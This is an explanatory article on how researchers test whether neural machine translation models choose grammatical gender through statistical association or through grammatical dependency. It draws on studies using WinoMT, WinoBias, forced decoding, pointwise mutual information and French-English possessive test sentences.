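# Statistical association or grammatical dependency: how researchers test the way neural translation models choose gender

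## How gender reaches a translation

Neural machine translation is translation by a neural network, a program that learns the task from examples instead of following hand-written rules. These programs often have to add information that the original lacks. The English word *librarian* can refer to a man or a woman, but Italian has *il bibliotecario* for a man and *la bibliotecaria* for a woman, so anyone translating the word into Italian has to choose a gender that the English noun doesn't specify.

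Sometimes a pronoun elsewhere in the English sentence shows which gender the translation needs. "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books" is about a female librarian, so the Italian should have *la bibliotecaria*. With *he* in place of *she*, it should have *il bibliotecario*. In *Are We Paying Attention to Her?*, Manna, Alishahi and colleagues (2025) took this pair from WinoMT, a set of English test sentences about people in various professions, and ran it through three English–Italian systems: OPUS-MT, NLLB-200 and mBART. All three gave the librarian the right gender both times. Italian usually drops the subject pronoun, and *she knows* and *he knows* both become *sa*, so if the article and noun are wrong, nothing later in the sentence corrects them.

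The systems may have written *la bibliotecaria* in the first sentence because they used its grammar, connecting *she* with *the librarian* and giving the Italian noun that person's gender. Or they may have relied on statistical association. If their training text mentioned many female librarians, they would have written the feminine form whatever the pronoun was. The first sentence alone can't show which explanation is right, since the Italian would be the same either way. The second sentence rules out a fixed habit about librarians, which could not produce a woman in one translation and a man in the other. But a crude shortcut, such as copying the gender of any pronoun in the sentence, would also get both translations right.

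In the same translations, OPUS-MT gave the analyst a gender that the English doesn't specify. It began both with *l'analista si è consultato*, where the masculine participle *consultato* marks the analyst as a man. This fits a masculine default, the tendency to choose masculine forms when nothing else determines the gender.

### Where languages mark gender

Linguists use "gender" for two things that often coincide. Grammatical gender is a noun class that determines the form of words that agree with the noun, such as *le* and *la* in French. Referential gender is the gender of the person a word refers to. The French word *banane* has only grammatical gender. *On the Integration of Linguistic Features into Statistical and Neural Machine Translation* (Vanmassenhove, 2019) uses an old textbook example in which a monkey eats a banana "because it was hungry" or "because it was ripe". In French,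 *it* becomes *il* in the first case, because *singe* (monkey) is masculine, and *elle* in the second, because *banane* is feminine. The translator has to work out what *it* refers to, but doesn't need to know anyone's sex.

English mostly uses referential gender. In "the doctor loves her job", an example from *Gender Lost In Translation* (Cabrera and Niehues, 2023), only *her* shows that the doctor is a woman. The German version, *die Ärztin liebt ihren Job*, shows it in the article, noun and possessive. The possessive marks two genders, because its stem *ihr-* matches the woman and its ending *-en* matches *Job*, which is masculine in German.

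*FairTranslate* (Jourdan, Chevalier and Favre, 2025) describes how French and English differ in marking gender. A French noun sets the gender of its determiner (*un* or *une*), its adjectives (*professionnel* or *professionnelle*) and some verb forms (*il est venu*, *elle est venue*). Many nouns for people also have two forms, such as *infirmier* and *infirmière* for a male and a female nurse. In English, *the professional nurse has come* stays the same whatever the nurse's gender. The English possessives *his* and *her* agree with the owner's gender, while French *son* and *sa* agree with the gender of the thing owned, so a woman's male dog is *son chien*.

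This last difference makes French-to-English translation a useful test too. *L'actrice a terminé son travail* means "the actress has finished her work", but *son* is masculine only because *travail* is. The model has to use *actrice* to choose between *his* and *her*. This is the reverse of English-to-Italian translation, where the model has to use the pronoun to choose the gender of the article and noun.

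French can mark gender in different places, and some expressions are epicene, meaning they have one form for both genders. Wisniewski, Zhu and colleagues (2022) separate four cases in *Biais de genre dans un système de traduction automatique neuronale*. Their companion paper, *Analyzing Gender Translation Errors to Identify Information Flows* (2022), counts these cases in 3,394 test sentences. Each sentence puts the masculine or feminine form of one profession into the frame "… a terminé son travail".

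| Where the French subject shows gender | Example | Share of test sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Article and noun | *la traductrice* (translator) | 53.0% |
| Article only | *la journaliste* | 24.2% |
| Noun only | *l'actrice* | 14.9% |
| Nowhere | *l'analyste* | 7.9% |

In English, only 5.5% of the same sentences had a noun that shows gender, like *actress*. When the French shows no gender, *his* and *her* are equally good translations, so a strong preference for one of them reflects a habit of the model rather than anything in the sentence.

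Italian resembles French in these respects, including the epicene *l'analista* of the opening example. German has three genders, and its articles also change with case, the marking of a noun's role in the sentence. *Der* is masculine in *der Bibliothekar*, "the (male) librarian", but feminine after *mit*, "with", as in *mit der Bibliothekarin*. When a model writes *der*, an experimenter therefore cannot yet tell which gender it has chosen. For this reason Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT*, scored full German translations but left German out of the experiments that read gender from the article alone.

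### How a Transformer translates

Nearly all current translation systems are Transformers, a type of neural network that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. A Transformer first splits the text into subwords, pieces from a fixed vocabulary, which in the French–English system of Wisniewski and colleagues had 32,000 entries per language. Frequent words stay whole and rare ones are split. The splits are based on statistics rather than grammar, and Vanmassenhove gives the example of *stormtroopers*, which becomes *stor*, *m*, *tro*, *op* and *ers*. Most profession names are split too. *Screening Gender Transfer in Neural Machine Translation* (Wisniewski, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) reports that of the 3,394 French profession nouns in its test sentences, 574 stayed whole, 2,278 split into two or three pieces, and 542 into four or more. The ending that makes a noun feminine may therefore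 be in a different piece from the part that names the profession.

The model then turns each subword into a list of numbers, 512 in this system, called its representation. At first, the list for French *son* is the same in every sentence. In a step called attention, the model computes a weight for every other subword that the given subword has access to. The weights are positive and add up to one. The model averages the other representations using these weights and mixes the result into the subword's own. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own weights, and the process repeats in each layer. This system has six layers with eight heads each. The result is a contextual representation, so the numbers for *son* can differ between a sentence about a postman and one about a female pharmacist.

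The systems of 2021 and 2022 used an encoder to read the source sentence and a decoder to write the translation from left to right. Wisniewski and colleagues describe the three places where attention operates in these systems. Encoder self-attention lets each source word draw on the words before and after it. Decoder self-attention lets each word of the translation draw only on the words before it. Cross-attention lets each word of the translation draw on the encoder's final representations of the source words.

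*La rédactrice a terminé son travail* should become "The writer has finished her work". The feminine gender of *la rédactrice* can reach the English possessive by several routes. Cross-attention may take it directly from the French noun. It may also have entered the representation of *writer* when the decoder produced that word, even though *writer* has no feminine form, and decoder self-attention may then carry it forward to the possessive. Or encoder self-attention may have added it to the representation of French *son*, where cross-attention picks it up. Wisniewski and colleagues point out that these routes are not mutually exclusive. This is one reason why we can infer little from a correct *her* about how the model chose it.

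According to *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026), decoder-only language models, the design behind today's chatbots, have since taken the lead in translation. They have no encoder and no cross-attention. The user gives the model a single text that contains an instruction ("Translate the following text from English into Italian"), then the English sentence, then the word "Italian" and a colon, and the model continues the text. These models are also much larger. TowerInstruct, a decoder-only model tuned for translation, has 1,024 attention heads and 7 billion adjustable numbers, about ninety times as many as the French–English system above.

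The change of design affects how a model can connect *librarian* with *she*. An encoder can include information from *she* in its representation of *librarian* because its attention runs in both directions. In a decoder-only model, each word has access only to what precedes it, so the representation of English *librarian* is complete before the model reaches *she*. The model has to connect the two later, whether at the pronoun, somewhere after it, or when it writes the Italian article and can draw on the whole English sentence. An account of how a 2021 system uses cross-attention therefore can't be applied to TowerInstruct without new experiments.

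### Probabilities and forced decoding

At each step, the decoder gives every subword in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, written p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁, s), where tᵢ is the subword, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁ is the translation so far, and s is the source sentence. The simplest procedure appends the most probable subword and repeats. Other procedures keep a few candidate translations and pick the best at the end.

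In the librarian example, the model has to write *il* or *la* after *con* ("with"), and that choice almost always determines the gender of the noun. Manna and colleagues checked this on the output of translation-tuned models and found that article and noun agreed in gender in 97% to 100% of cases. They could therefore treat the article as the point where the model chooses a gender, and compare the probabilities of the most likely masculine article and the most likely feminine one.

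Finished translations are a less precise test because many of them cannot be scored. In the 2021 experiments, 29.5% of the English translations contained neither *his* nor *her*. Some of these properly avoided the possessive ("the programmer has finished working"), but others were badly wrong. A French sentence about a female inspector who had finished her work came out as "The young man bent on to work."

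In forced decoding, the researcher makes the model follow a given translation up to the word being studied, then reads off the probabilities there. Wisniewski and colleagues forced their system to begin "The [profession] has finished" and recorded the probabilities of *his* and *her*. When the French article and noun were both masculine, *his* had an average probability of 0.589 and *her* 0.037. When both were feminine, the averages were 0.278 for *his* and 0.216 for *her*. The feminine cue made *her* nearly six times as probable, but *his* was still more probable on average. A count of finished translations would record many of those sentences as failures and would not show the shift.

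With this method, the researcher supplies the English noun, so the model does not have to produce it, and the probabilities describe a sentence the model might never have written on its own. They are good evidence about how the model weighs *his* against *her* in that position, but weaker evidence about what a user would have received.

### Where the two explanations part

A model that works by association will choose the right gender when the sentence fits the stereotype, so it will look as if it had followed the grammar. If a sentence refers to a librarian as *she*, for example, association and grammar both lead to the Italian *la bibliotecaria*. If the pronoun is *he*, association still leads to *la bibliotecaria*, but the grammar requires *il bibliotecario*. A test set full of stereotypical sentences would therefore give a high score to a model that ignores pronouns altogether.

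The two kinds of model would also make different mistakes. A model that always associates a profession with the same gender will translate some men as women and some women as men. Manna and colleagues report that ChatGPT did this in September 2025, translating a male housekeeper as *la governante* and a female farmer as *il contadino*. The housekeeper is stronger evidence, because a model that simply defaulted to the masculine would make the same error with the farmer but not with the housekeeper. In July 2026 ChatGPT again wrote *la governante* for a housekeeper who received soup "because he helped clean the room". The Italian had no pronoun, so a reader would have no hint that the housekeeper was a man. If a model instead tracked pronouns but attached them to the wrong person, its errors would depend much more on sentence structure than on profession.

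Manna and colleagues argue that scores which cannot separate ignored cues from learned bias hold back the search for targeted remedies. If the trouble lies in associations, the obvious remedy is to change the training text, for instance by adding copies of sentences with the genders swapped, so that male housekeepers appear as often as female ones. If the model fails to carry the cue from the source into the translation, balancing professions may not help much, and the model needs training that penalizes ignoring the cue. Wisniewski and colleagues tried a version of this in 2022, adding a penalty during training whenever the system confused *his*, *her* and *its*. For French subjects with a feminine article, the share of correct possessives rose by two to three percentage points, from about a third.

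## Statistical association and how it is measured

Researchers use "association" and "bias" for at least three tendencies, each of which can lead a model to write *his* about a woman. The masculine default is a tendency to use masculine forms whatever the profession. A profession link ties one profession to one gender, so that the model always translates nurses as women, for instance. A target-language pull comes from the other words in the translation. After "The writer has finished", *his* is a more likely next word than *her* in English usage, whatever the French sentence contained.

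### How the tendencies differ

The masculine default is easiest to see in translation from a language like Turkish, whose pronoun *o* can mean "he" or "she". In *Examining Covert Gender Bias* (2021), four commercial systems translated Turkish sentences about occupations into English. Google used a female pronoun in 1.11% of cases, Amazon in 1.18%, Microsoft in 3.83% and Systran in 5.07%. By comparison, women made up 31.78% of the Turkish workforce in 2020 and 47% of the American one.

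The same systems consistently used female pronouns for nurses, fashion designers and beauticians. A masculine default cannot produce that, so the systems must also have linked professions with gender. Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018), in *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, found signs of both the default and these links in Google Translate. Female pronouns were rarer in its output than women were in American occupations, where their share averaged 35.94%. The rate of female pronouns also varied less between occupations than women's actual share did, with a variance of about 0.028 against 0.067. A strong default would have this effect because it reduces the differences between professions.

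A model can strongly favor one gender when a sentence doesn't specify any and still follow the sentence when it does. When Manna and colleagues replaced *he* and *she* with *they*, a translation-tuned model called TowerPlus chose masculine forms in 89% to 93% of cases. TowerPlus was also the best of the five models compared at following *he* and *she*. The strength of a model's default therefore reveals little about how well it uses gender evidence in a sentence.

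The target-language pull overlaps with the other two tendencies, since English text may contain *his* more often than *her* overall, but *her* more often near *nurse*. The pull needs only the words that the model has already written, so it would still operate without the source sentence. A profession link can also start from the source, as when English *housekeeper* leads directly to Italian *la governante*.

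### Pointwise mutual information

The usual measure of how strongly two words go together is pointwise mutual information, or PMI. It compares how often they occur together with how often they would do so by chance if they were unrelated:

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y)) ]

Here p(x) and p(y) are the probabilities of finding each word in a stretch of text, such as a sentence, and p(x, y) is the probability of finding both. If the words are unrelated, p(x, y) equals p(x) × p(y), so the fraction is 1 and its logarithm, the score, is 0. The score is positive when the words occur together more often than chance would predict and negative when they do so less often. With logarithms to base 2, the score rises by one point each time the fraction doubles.

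Take an invented collection of 1,000 sentences, each with one of four professions and either *he* or *she*.

| Profession | With *he* | With *she* | Total | PMI with *he* | PMI with *she* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 25 | 75 | 100 | −1.58 | 1.58 |
| librarian | 50 | 50 | 100 | −0.58 | 1.00 |
| analyst | 150 | 50 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| mechanic | 525 | 75 | 600 | 0.22 | −1.00 |
| All | 750 | 250 | 1,000 | | |

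For *nurse* and *she*, p(nurse) is 100/1,000, or 0.1, and p(she) is 250/1,000, or 0.25. If the words were unrelated, they would occur together with probability 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, or in 25 of the 1,000 sentences. They occur together in 75, three times as many, so the score is log₂ 3, or 1.58. For *nurse* and *he*, the expected number is 75 sentences and the actual number is 25, so the score is −1.58.

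The word *analyst* has a PMI of zero with both pronouns, although it occurs with *he* three times as often as with *she*. This is because *he* is three times as frequent as *she* in the whole collection, and PMI measures only departures from what those overall frequencies predict. It therefore captures a profession's association with a gender but not the collection's general preference for the masculine. *Librarian* occurs equally often with each pronoun, yet has a PMI of 1 with *she*. *Quantifying Gender Bias Towards Politicians in Cross-Lingual Language Models* (2021) explains a score of zero as meaning that a word appears as often with one gender as with the others. For raw counts, this is true only if the genders are equally frequent in the text.

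Subtracting the PMI with *she* from the PMI with *he* gives one score per profession: −3.17 for the nurse, −1.58 for the librarian, 0 for the analyst and 1.22 for the mechanic. To predict what a model that copied the frequencies would do, we add back the default, which is 1.58 on this logarithmic scale because *he* outnumbers *she* by three to one. The librarian then scores 0, an even chance, and the analyst scores 1.58, or three to one for *he*. A model can therefore write *he* for analysts without any particular link between analysts and men.

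van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022), in *The Birth of Bias*, applied this subtraction to real text, about 90 million words of English Wikipedia. They counted how often 54 occupation words occurred within 35 words of terms like *she* and *woman* or their male counterparts, and compared the scores with American labour statistics. PMI with female words had a correlation of −0.23 with the labour figures, PMI with male words 0.12, and the difference between the two 0.33. Even the best of these is weak. The words around a profession in Wikipedia reveal little about how many women work in it.

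PMI also does not account for whom a pronoun refers to. "The nurse told the farmer that he could go home" adds one to the count for *nurse* and *he*, even though *he* refers to the farmer. A few such sentences can considerably change the score of a rare word. In the Wikipedia text, *nurse* occurs 783 times and *receptionist* only 66.

### Stereotypes from labour statistics

Most test sets for gender bias don't use PMI or any other count from a model's training text. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) built WinoBias around 40 occupations, using figures from the US Department of Labor. About 90% of nurses in those figures are women, so a sentence that calls a nurse *she* counts as stereotypical and one that calls a nurse *he* counts as anti-stereotypical. WinoMT, the source of the librarian sentences, combines WinoBias with Winogender, a smaller set that Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018)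 wrote to test programs that work out which expressions refer to the same person. Rudinger and colleagues compared the programs' bias with gender statistics from text as well as with employment figures.

Newer test sets still use real-world data. Jourdan and colleagues label the engineer in FairTranslate as male-stereotyped because of the occupation's real gender distribution. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) compares the gender of occupations in Spanish and French translations from Basque with labour statistics for the Basque Country. Researchers can consult public labour figures, but usually not the training text of commercial systems. Labour figures are also the right measure for testing whether translations misrepresent working women. But a model learns from text, where the proportions can be quite different.

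Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, could compare a model's output with its training text because the Allen Institute for AI has published both its OLMo language models and the text they were trained on, Dolma. They sampled 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations and counted gendered words in the same sentences as the occupation. Only 28 occupations occurred more often with female words, and women were less represented in the text than in the American workforce. The output of the first OLMo model, before any further training, closely matched the text, though women appeared in it even less often.

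Later models from the same family show the opposite tendency. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked versions of OLMo 3 for stories about people in 15 occupations without giving a gender. Except in the most heavily male occupations, women made up a larger share of the characters than of American workers. Each stage of further training strengthened the tendency: the odds of a female character rose to 2.31, then 2.77, then 3.14 times those of the original model. The training text for the first stage cannot explain the change, because female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7% and most of the 15 occupations appeared mainly with men. Although these models wrote stories in English and the translation systems above have the opposite default, the results make it risky to infer a model's associations from labour figures,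 or even from part of its training text.

The risk affects the label "anti-stereotypical". Suppose that 80% of real librarians were women, and a model had learned from the invented sentences above, where librarians are men as often as women. A test set would label "the librarian … he" as anti-stereotypical. If the model wrote *il bibliotecario*, it would get credit for overcoming a stereotype it had not learned. Labels that don't match the model's associations also reduce the difference between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical scores. A small difference may therefore mean that a model relies little on association, or only that the labels fit it badly.

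Labels based on labour statistics are still useful. Van der Wal and colleagues trained a small language model on their Wikipedia text, and the gender lean of its occupation words correlated with labour statistics at about 0.4, slightly more than the PMI scores did. The model therefore learned some of the real pattern from features of the text that PMI does not capture. Surveys may be a better source of labels. In *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Farkas and Németh (2020) used Google Translate to translate sentences into English from Hungarian, which has no gendered pronouns. The pronouns in the translations matched Hungarians' perceptions of which jobs are masculine or feminine more closely than they matched the actual shares of men and women.

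### The French–English test set

The most detailed measurements of association in translation come from the French–English sentences of Wisniewski and colleagues. They first tried to write a French version of the Winogender sentences, but the correct French gender was too often unclear. In "The chief gave the housekeeper a tip because he was helpful", for example, *he* could refer to the chief. They instead used the frame introduced earlier, "[DET] [N] a terminé son travail", where DET is the article and N the profession.

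The professions come from a Belgian guide to feminine job titles that gives the masculine and feminine forms of each, so half of the 3,394 sentences are masculine. Since only the subject changes, any difference between two translations must come from the profession or its gender. However, the test covers only one sentence structure, in which the possessive is always close to the subject.

The researchers' own system, trained on 4.8 million sentence pairs, chose the right possessive in 52.4% of the sentences. That is close to chance, but random guessing would do equally well on both genders, while the system was right for 78.5% of the masculine sentences and 26.3% of the feminine ones. The European Commission's translation service, eTranslation, got 90.9% right.

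The system's choices among the four ways described earlier of marking gender in French changed as the evidence that the person was a woman grew. The percentages are shares of translations.

| Feminine marking in French | Example | *her* | *his* | Neither | *her* in eTranslation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | *l'analyste* | 0.7% | 80.1% | 19.2% | 4.4% |
| Noun only | *l'actrice* | 7.2% | 59.4% | 33.4% | 91.6% |
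| Article only | *la journaliste* | 31.6% | 43.9% | 24.5% | 93.0% |
| Article and noun | *la traductrice* | 33.3% | 18.5% | 48.2% | 94.0% |

Among the translations that contained *his* or *her*, the share with *her* rose from 1% with no marking to 11% with a feminine noun, 42% with a feminine article and 64% with both. The system responded to each cue, and far more to the article than to the ending of the noun. If it had merely defaulted to the masculine, the share would have been the same in all four cases.

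The table also shows that the low feminine score has more than one cause. Almost half of the translations of sentences with a feminine article and noun contained neither *his* nor *her*. Some French feminine job titles are also names of machines, such as *cafetière*, which can mean a woman who serves coffee or a coffee maker. A system that reads the word as the machine will write *its*, an error that has nothing to do with a preference for men.

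When the French sentence gave no gender, eTranslation wrote *his* in 94.1% of cases, a stronger default than the small system's. But when the French showed that the person was a woman, it wrote *her* in more than 91% of cases. Wisniewski and colleagues first suggested that eTranslation must have a special process for transferring gender. In the later journal article, they pointed instead to the system's training text, which eTranslation's head of development had described in an interview as mostly free of gender bias. They did not test either explanation.

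Wisniewski and colleagues also tested mBART, a multilingual model with 610 million parameters, trained on at least a hundred times as much English text as their own system. When both the article and the noun showed gender, mBART was right for 72.8% of masculine sentences and 60.6% of feminine ones. When only the article did, it was right for 84.1% and 65.4%. Their own system got about a third of the feminine sentences right in both cases. The larger model, trained on more text, therefore had a smaller gap between the genders, but it was still more accurate on masculine sentences.

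Accuracy is a poor measure of pronoun preference in sentences with no gender marking, because each one is in the test set twice, once with *his* as the right answer and once with *her*. A system that always wrote *his* would be wrong exactly half of the time, which is the error rate the researchers expected from an unbiased system. They took a higher error rate as a sign that a system preferred one pronoun. Their own system's 40.4% accuracy on these sentences is half of the 80.8% of translations that contained either pronoun. Its preference shows only when the pronouns are counted separately, with *his* in 80.1% of translations and *her* in 0.7%.

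To find out where that preference came from, Wisniewski and colleagues used a program that matches each French word in the training text with the English word that translates it. The program matched *son* with *its* in 27.94% of cases, *his* in 18.28%, *the* in 7.24%, *her* in 6.42% and *sound* in 1.37% (the French noun *son* means "sound"). *His* was nearly three times as frequent as *her*. These counts cover owners of every kind, so they are evidence about the masculine default, not about links to particular professions.

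When French gave no gender, *his* made up 99% of the translations that used *his* or *her*, compared with the 74% expected if the system had copied these proportions. Some of the difference probably comes from how the system chooses words. In forced decoding, *his* had an average probability of 0.485 in these sentences and *her* 0.074. With a gap that large, a system that always writes the most likely word will write *his* almost every time. The same effect may help explain why female pronouns were so much rarer in the commercial systems' translations than women are in the workforce.

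### A language model without the source

To measure how much of the preference for *his* comes from English alone, which the alignment counts do not show, Wisniewski and colleagues trained a language model in 2022. A language model predicts the next word of a text from the words before it, so it computes p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁), without the source sentence s. They gave it the same dimensions as their translation system's decoder and trained it on the English half of the same sentence pairs. They then ran it through the same forced decoding as the translation model.

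| Article in French | Noun shows gender | *his*, with source | *her*, with source | *his*, English only | *her*, English only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine | yes | 0.278 | 0.216 | 0.158 | 0.022 |
| Feminine | no | 0.213 | 0.248 | 0.098 | 0.022 |
| Masculine | yes | 0.589 | 0.037 | 0.158 | 0.022 |
| Masculine | no | 0.548 | 0.036 | 0.104 | 0.016 |
| Epicene (*l'*) | yes | 0.588 | 0.055 | 0.182 | 0.021 |
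| Epicene (*l'*) | no | 0.485 | 0.074 | 0.109 | 0.016 |

Without the source, *his* was four to nine times as probable as *her* in every condition, but it is only about twice as frequent in the English training text as a whole. The target-language context, "The [profession] has finished", must therefore make *his* more likely than its frequency alone would.

The French sentence still had a large effect. *Her* was nearly six times as probable with a feminine article and noun as with masculine ones. Comparing masculine and feminine sources is the right way to measure this effect, because the French word *son* makes any possessive more likely. *Her* was more probable with a masculine subject than in the language model, which has no French input, and *his* was more probable with a feminine subject (0.278) than in the language model (0.158).

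*His* remained ahead when both the article and the noun were feminine, but *her* led by 0.248 to 0.213 when only the article was feminine.

The ratio of *his* to *her* reconciles the two findings. In the rows where the article and noun both show gender, the ratio was about 7 to 1 from English alone, 16 to 1 with a masculine French subject, and 1.3 to 1 with a feminine one. Changing the subject from masculine to feminine divided the ratio by about twelve, but it started so high that *his* was still slightly more likely than *her*.

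Neither feminine row should carry much weight on its own. In the finished translations the order was reversed, with *her* more common than *his* when article and noun were both feminine, and less common when only the article was. Forced decoding supplies the correct English noun, while in free translation the system often got the noun wrong and wrote neither pronoun. The probabilities also depend on how common words are and how the system splits them into subwords, as a later section explains.

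The language model is also a stand-in for the decoder. The decoder always had a French sentence during training, so its preferences among English words may be weaker or stronger than those of a model trained only on English. Wisniewski and colleagues mention a less laborious alternative, masking every source word in the translation model itself, which would avoid part of this problem. Because the probabilities are averages over all professions, they also cannot separate a general preference for one pronoun from associations with particular professions. An average of 0.022 for *her* could combine a high value after *nurse* with a tiny one after *mechanic*.

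In the journal article, Wisniewski and colleagues concluded from other experiments that correlations between English words cause most of the imbalance between *his* and *her*, whatever the gender of the French subject, but said this needed confirmation. The language model favoured *his* without any French input, which supports the claim about English. The twelvefold shift counts against the idea that the French gender matters little.

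They also proposed a reason why training leaves the French cue too weak. Training adjusts a model more when its errors are larger. *His* is frequent and easy to predict from English alone, so the model learns little from sentences about men about how the French subject determines the possessive. It has to learn this from sentences about women, which are less common. To test this explanation, the researchers gave the trained model one more training step on the masculine test sentences and, separately, one on the feminine ones, and compared the sizes of the adjustments. The masculine adjustments were 65% to 77% as large as the feminine ones in the encoder, which reads the French, and 72% to 95% as large in the decoder.

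Larger adjustments for feminine sentences would follow from almost any explanation, because the system makes more mistakes on them. The difference between encoder and decoder is more informative. The gap between feminine and masculine sentences is widest in the encoder, which fits the idea that the system had learned too little about gender from the French. But the researchers measured this gap after training and on their own test sentences, so it is indirect evidence about what happened during training.

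## Grammatical dependency: agreement, binding and coreference

A grammatical dependency is a relation between two words, fixed by sentence structure, that makes the form of one depend on a feature of the other. In French, an article has to match its noun in gender, and some participles have to match their subject. A reflexive pronoun such as *herself* usually has to refer to someone in the same clause. Grammar rules out only some of the people an ordinary *she* might refer to, and the reader has to choose among the rest.

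### Agreement with nouns and subjects

Greville Corbett's *Agreement* builds on a definition of agreement in which the form of one word varies systematically with a property of another. Two words that happen to share a gender do not agree in this sense. One can test for agreement by changing one word and seeing whether the other changes. In "the cooks make pancakes", changing *cooks* to *cook* requires *makes*, while changing *pancakes* to *bread* doesn't affect the verb, so the verb agrees with its subject and not with its object.

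Inside a noun phrase, articles and adjectives agree with the noun, so Italian has *il nuovo quadro* ("the new picture") but *la nuova tela* ("the new painting"). With nouns for people, though, the gender does not always come from the noun. *ConGA*, a set of guidelines for marking gender in translations (Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti, 2026), gives the example of Italian *insegnante* ("teacher"), which has one form for both genders. An old female teacher is a *vecchia insegnante* and an old male teacher is a *vecchio insegnante*. The Serbo-Croatian noun *sudija* ("judge") works similarly. In the handbook chapter *Agreement*, Wechsler (2021) uses it to argue against the idea that agreement copies the noun's gender onto the adjective, since *sudija* has no gender to copy. On his account, the noun and the adjective both supply information about the same person, and agreement only requires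 that information to be compatible. So when a model writes the French phrase *la journaliste*, it needs information about the journalist to choose *la*, because the noun does not determine the article.

Verbs and participles can agree with their subjects too. Italian participles do so after *essere* ("to be"), which is why *consultato* marked the analyst as a man in the opening example. French participles after *avoir* ("to have") do not agree with the subject, so *a terminé* is the same after *la rédactrice* and *le rédacteur*. In the French–English test sentences, only the subject can show the person's gender.

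A translation can have correct agreement and still have the wrong gender. If the English source uses *he* for a librarian and a model writes *la bibliotecaria*, the article and noun match, and the phrase is grammatical Italian. Matching articles and nouns are good evidence that a model knows Italian agreement, but not that it used the English pronoun.

### What binding theory settles

Binding theory describes how sentence structure restricts what a pronoun can refer to. *Anaphoric binding* (Müller 2021) explains the version that Noam Chomsky proposed in 1981, which has three principles. Principle A requires a reflexive to have its antecedent, the expression it refers back to, within a local domain, roughly the clause. Principle B forbids an ordinary pronoun from having its antecedent in that domain. Principle C forbids a name or other full noun phrase from having a binding antecedent anywhere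 in the sentence.

In "Peter thinks that Mary likes herself", *herself* must refer to Mary. If we replace *herself* with *her*, the pronoun cannot refer to Mary. In "Mary thinks that Peter likes her", *her* can refer to Mary or some other woman. In "He thinks that Mary likes Peter", *he* cannot refer to Peter.

Binding depends on how words group into phrases. An antecedent binds a pronoun only if it "c-commands" the pronoun, meaning that neither contains the other and the smallest branching phrase around the antecedent also contains the pronoun. In "Peter's brother admires himself", the smallest such phrase around *Peter* is *Peter's brother*, which does not contain *himself*, so *himself* must refer to the brother. A rule based on word order alone, such as "take the first man in the sentence", would wrongly give *Peter*.

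Sentence structure does not always limit a reflexive to one possible antecedent. Müller gives the pair "John showed Mary herself" and "John showed Mary himself". The structure allows either John or Mary as the antecedent, and only the gender of the reflexive shows which one is meant. If we replace the names with professions, as in "The analyst showed the librarian herself", a reader cannot tell whether "herself" refers to the analyst or the librarian.

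Reflexives would make good test sentences for translation into Italian because they usually have only one possible antecedent. "The librarian cut herself" requires *la bibliotecaria si è tagliata*, so a masculine translation would clearly be wrong. The best-known test sets mostly rely on ordinary pronouns, which are harder to interpret.

### Ordinary pronouns

Two expressions corefer when they refer to the same person or thing. Grammar limits what an ordinary pronoun can refer to but doesn't determine it. In "The analyst told the librarian that she had a visitor", *she* can refer to the analyst, the librarian or a woman from an earlier sentence, and Principle B rules out none of them.

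Agreement is also looser outside the clause. English speakers can call a ship *it* or *she*. Wechsler points out that they can switch between sentences ("it righted itself. She is a fine ship") but not within the binding domain, where "it righted herself" is ungrammatical. The Serbo-Croatian noun *devojče* ("girl") is grammatically neuter, but a pronoun in the next sentence can be either neuter, matching the noun's gender, or feminine, matching the girl's sex.

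Corbett (2022) describes a general pattern behind such cases, using a scale of four positions: modifiers of the noun, predicates, relative pronouns and personal pronouns. When a noun allows agreement with either its form or its meaning, agreement with meaning is at least as likely at each position as at the one before. British English, for example, allows "the committee have agreed", with a plural verb for a group of people, but not "these committee". French *la* in *la rédactrice* is at the strict end of the scale and English personal pronouns are at the loose end, so a model translating from one to the other has to move between very different kinds of rule.

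### From *la rédactrice* to *her*

When *La rédactrice a terminé son travail* becomes "The writer has finished her work", no single rule connects *la* with *her*. The model has to find the writer's gender in the French subject, work out that the work is hers, and choose the English possessive that matches her. *Son* does not show the owner's gender because it agrees with *travail*.

French grammar does not determine whose work *son travail* refers to. If the previous sentence were about a man called Paul who had left a report unfinished, *son travail* could mean Paul's work, and the right translation would be *his*. The test sentence mentions only one person, so readers take her to be the owner, and this coreference makes *her* correct.

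Wisniewski and colleagues note that some uses of the French masculine have long been generic, so *le rédacteur* may refer to a writer whose gender is unknown. In that case, *his* adds information that the French lacks. They still count *his* as correct for every masculine subject, which is a reasonable simplification but slightly favors a system with a masculine default.

### The two kinds of WinoBias sentence

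WinoBias has two kinds of sentence, which differ in whether syntax is enough to find the antecedent. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) gives an example of each. In "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", *he* could grammatically refer to either person. We choose the physician because we know that busy physicians hire secretaries. Zhao and colleagues call sentences like this Type 1.

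The Type 2 example is "The secretary called the physician and told him about a new patient". The secretary is the subject of *told* and *him* is the object, so Principle B prevents *him* from referring to the secretary. That leaves the physician, but only if we assume the pronoun refers to someone in the sentence, since Principle B would also allow *him* to be someone the sentence doesn't mention.

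The 2018 experiments tested programs that resolve coreference in English, not translation systems. Zhao and colleagues scored each program separately on stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. The scores are F1, which combines the share of a program's links that are correct with the share of all correct links that it finds.

| Program | Type 1 (world knowledge), stereotypical | Type 1, anti-stereotypical | Type 2 (syntax), stereotypical | Type 2, anti-stereotypical |
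|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 76.7 | 37.5 | 50.5 | 29.2 |
| Learned weights for chosen features | 66.7 | 56.0 | 73.0 | 57.4 |
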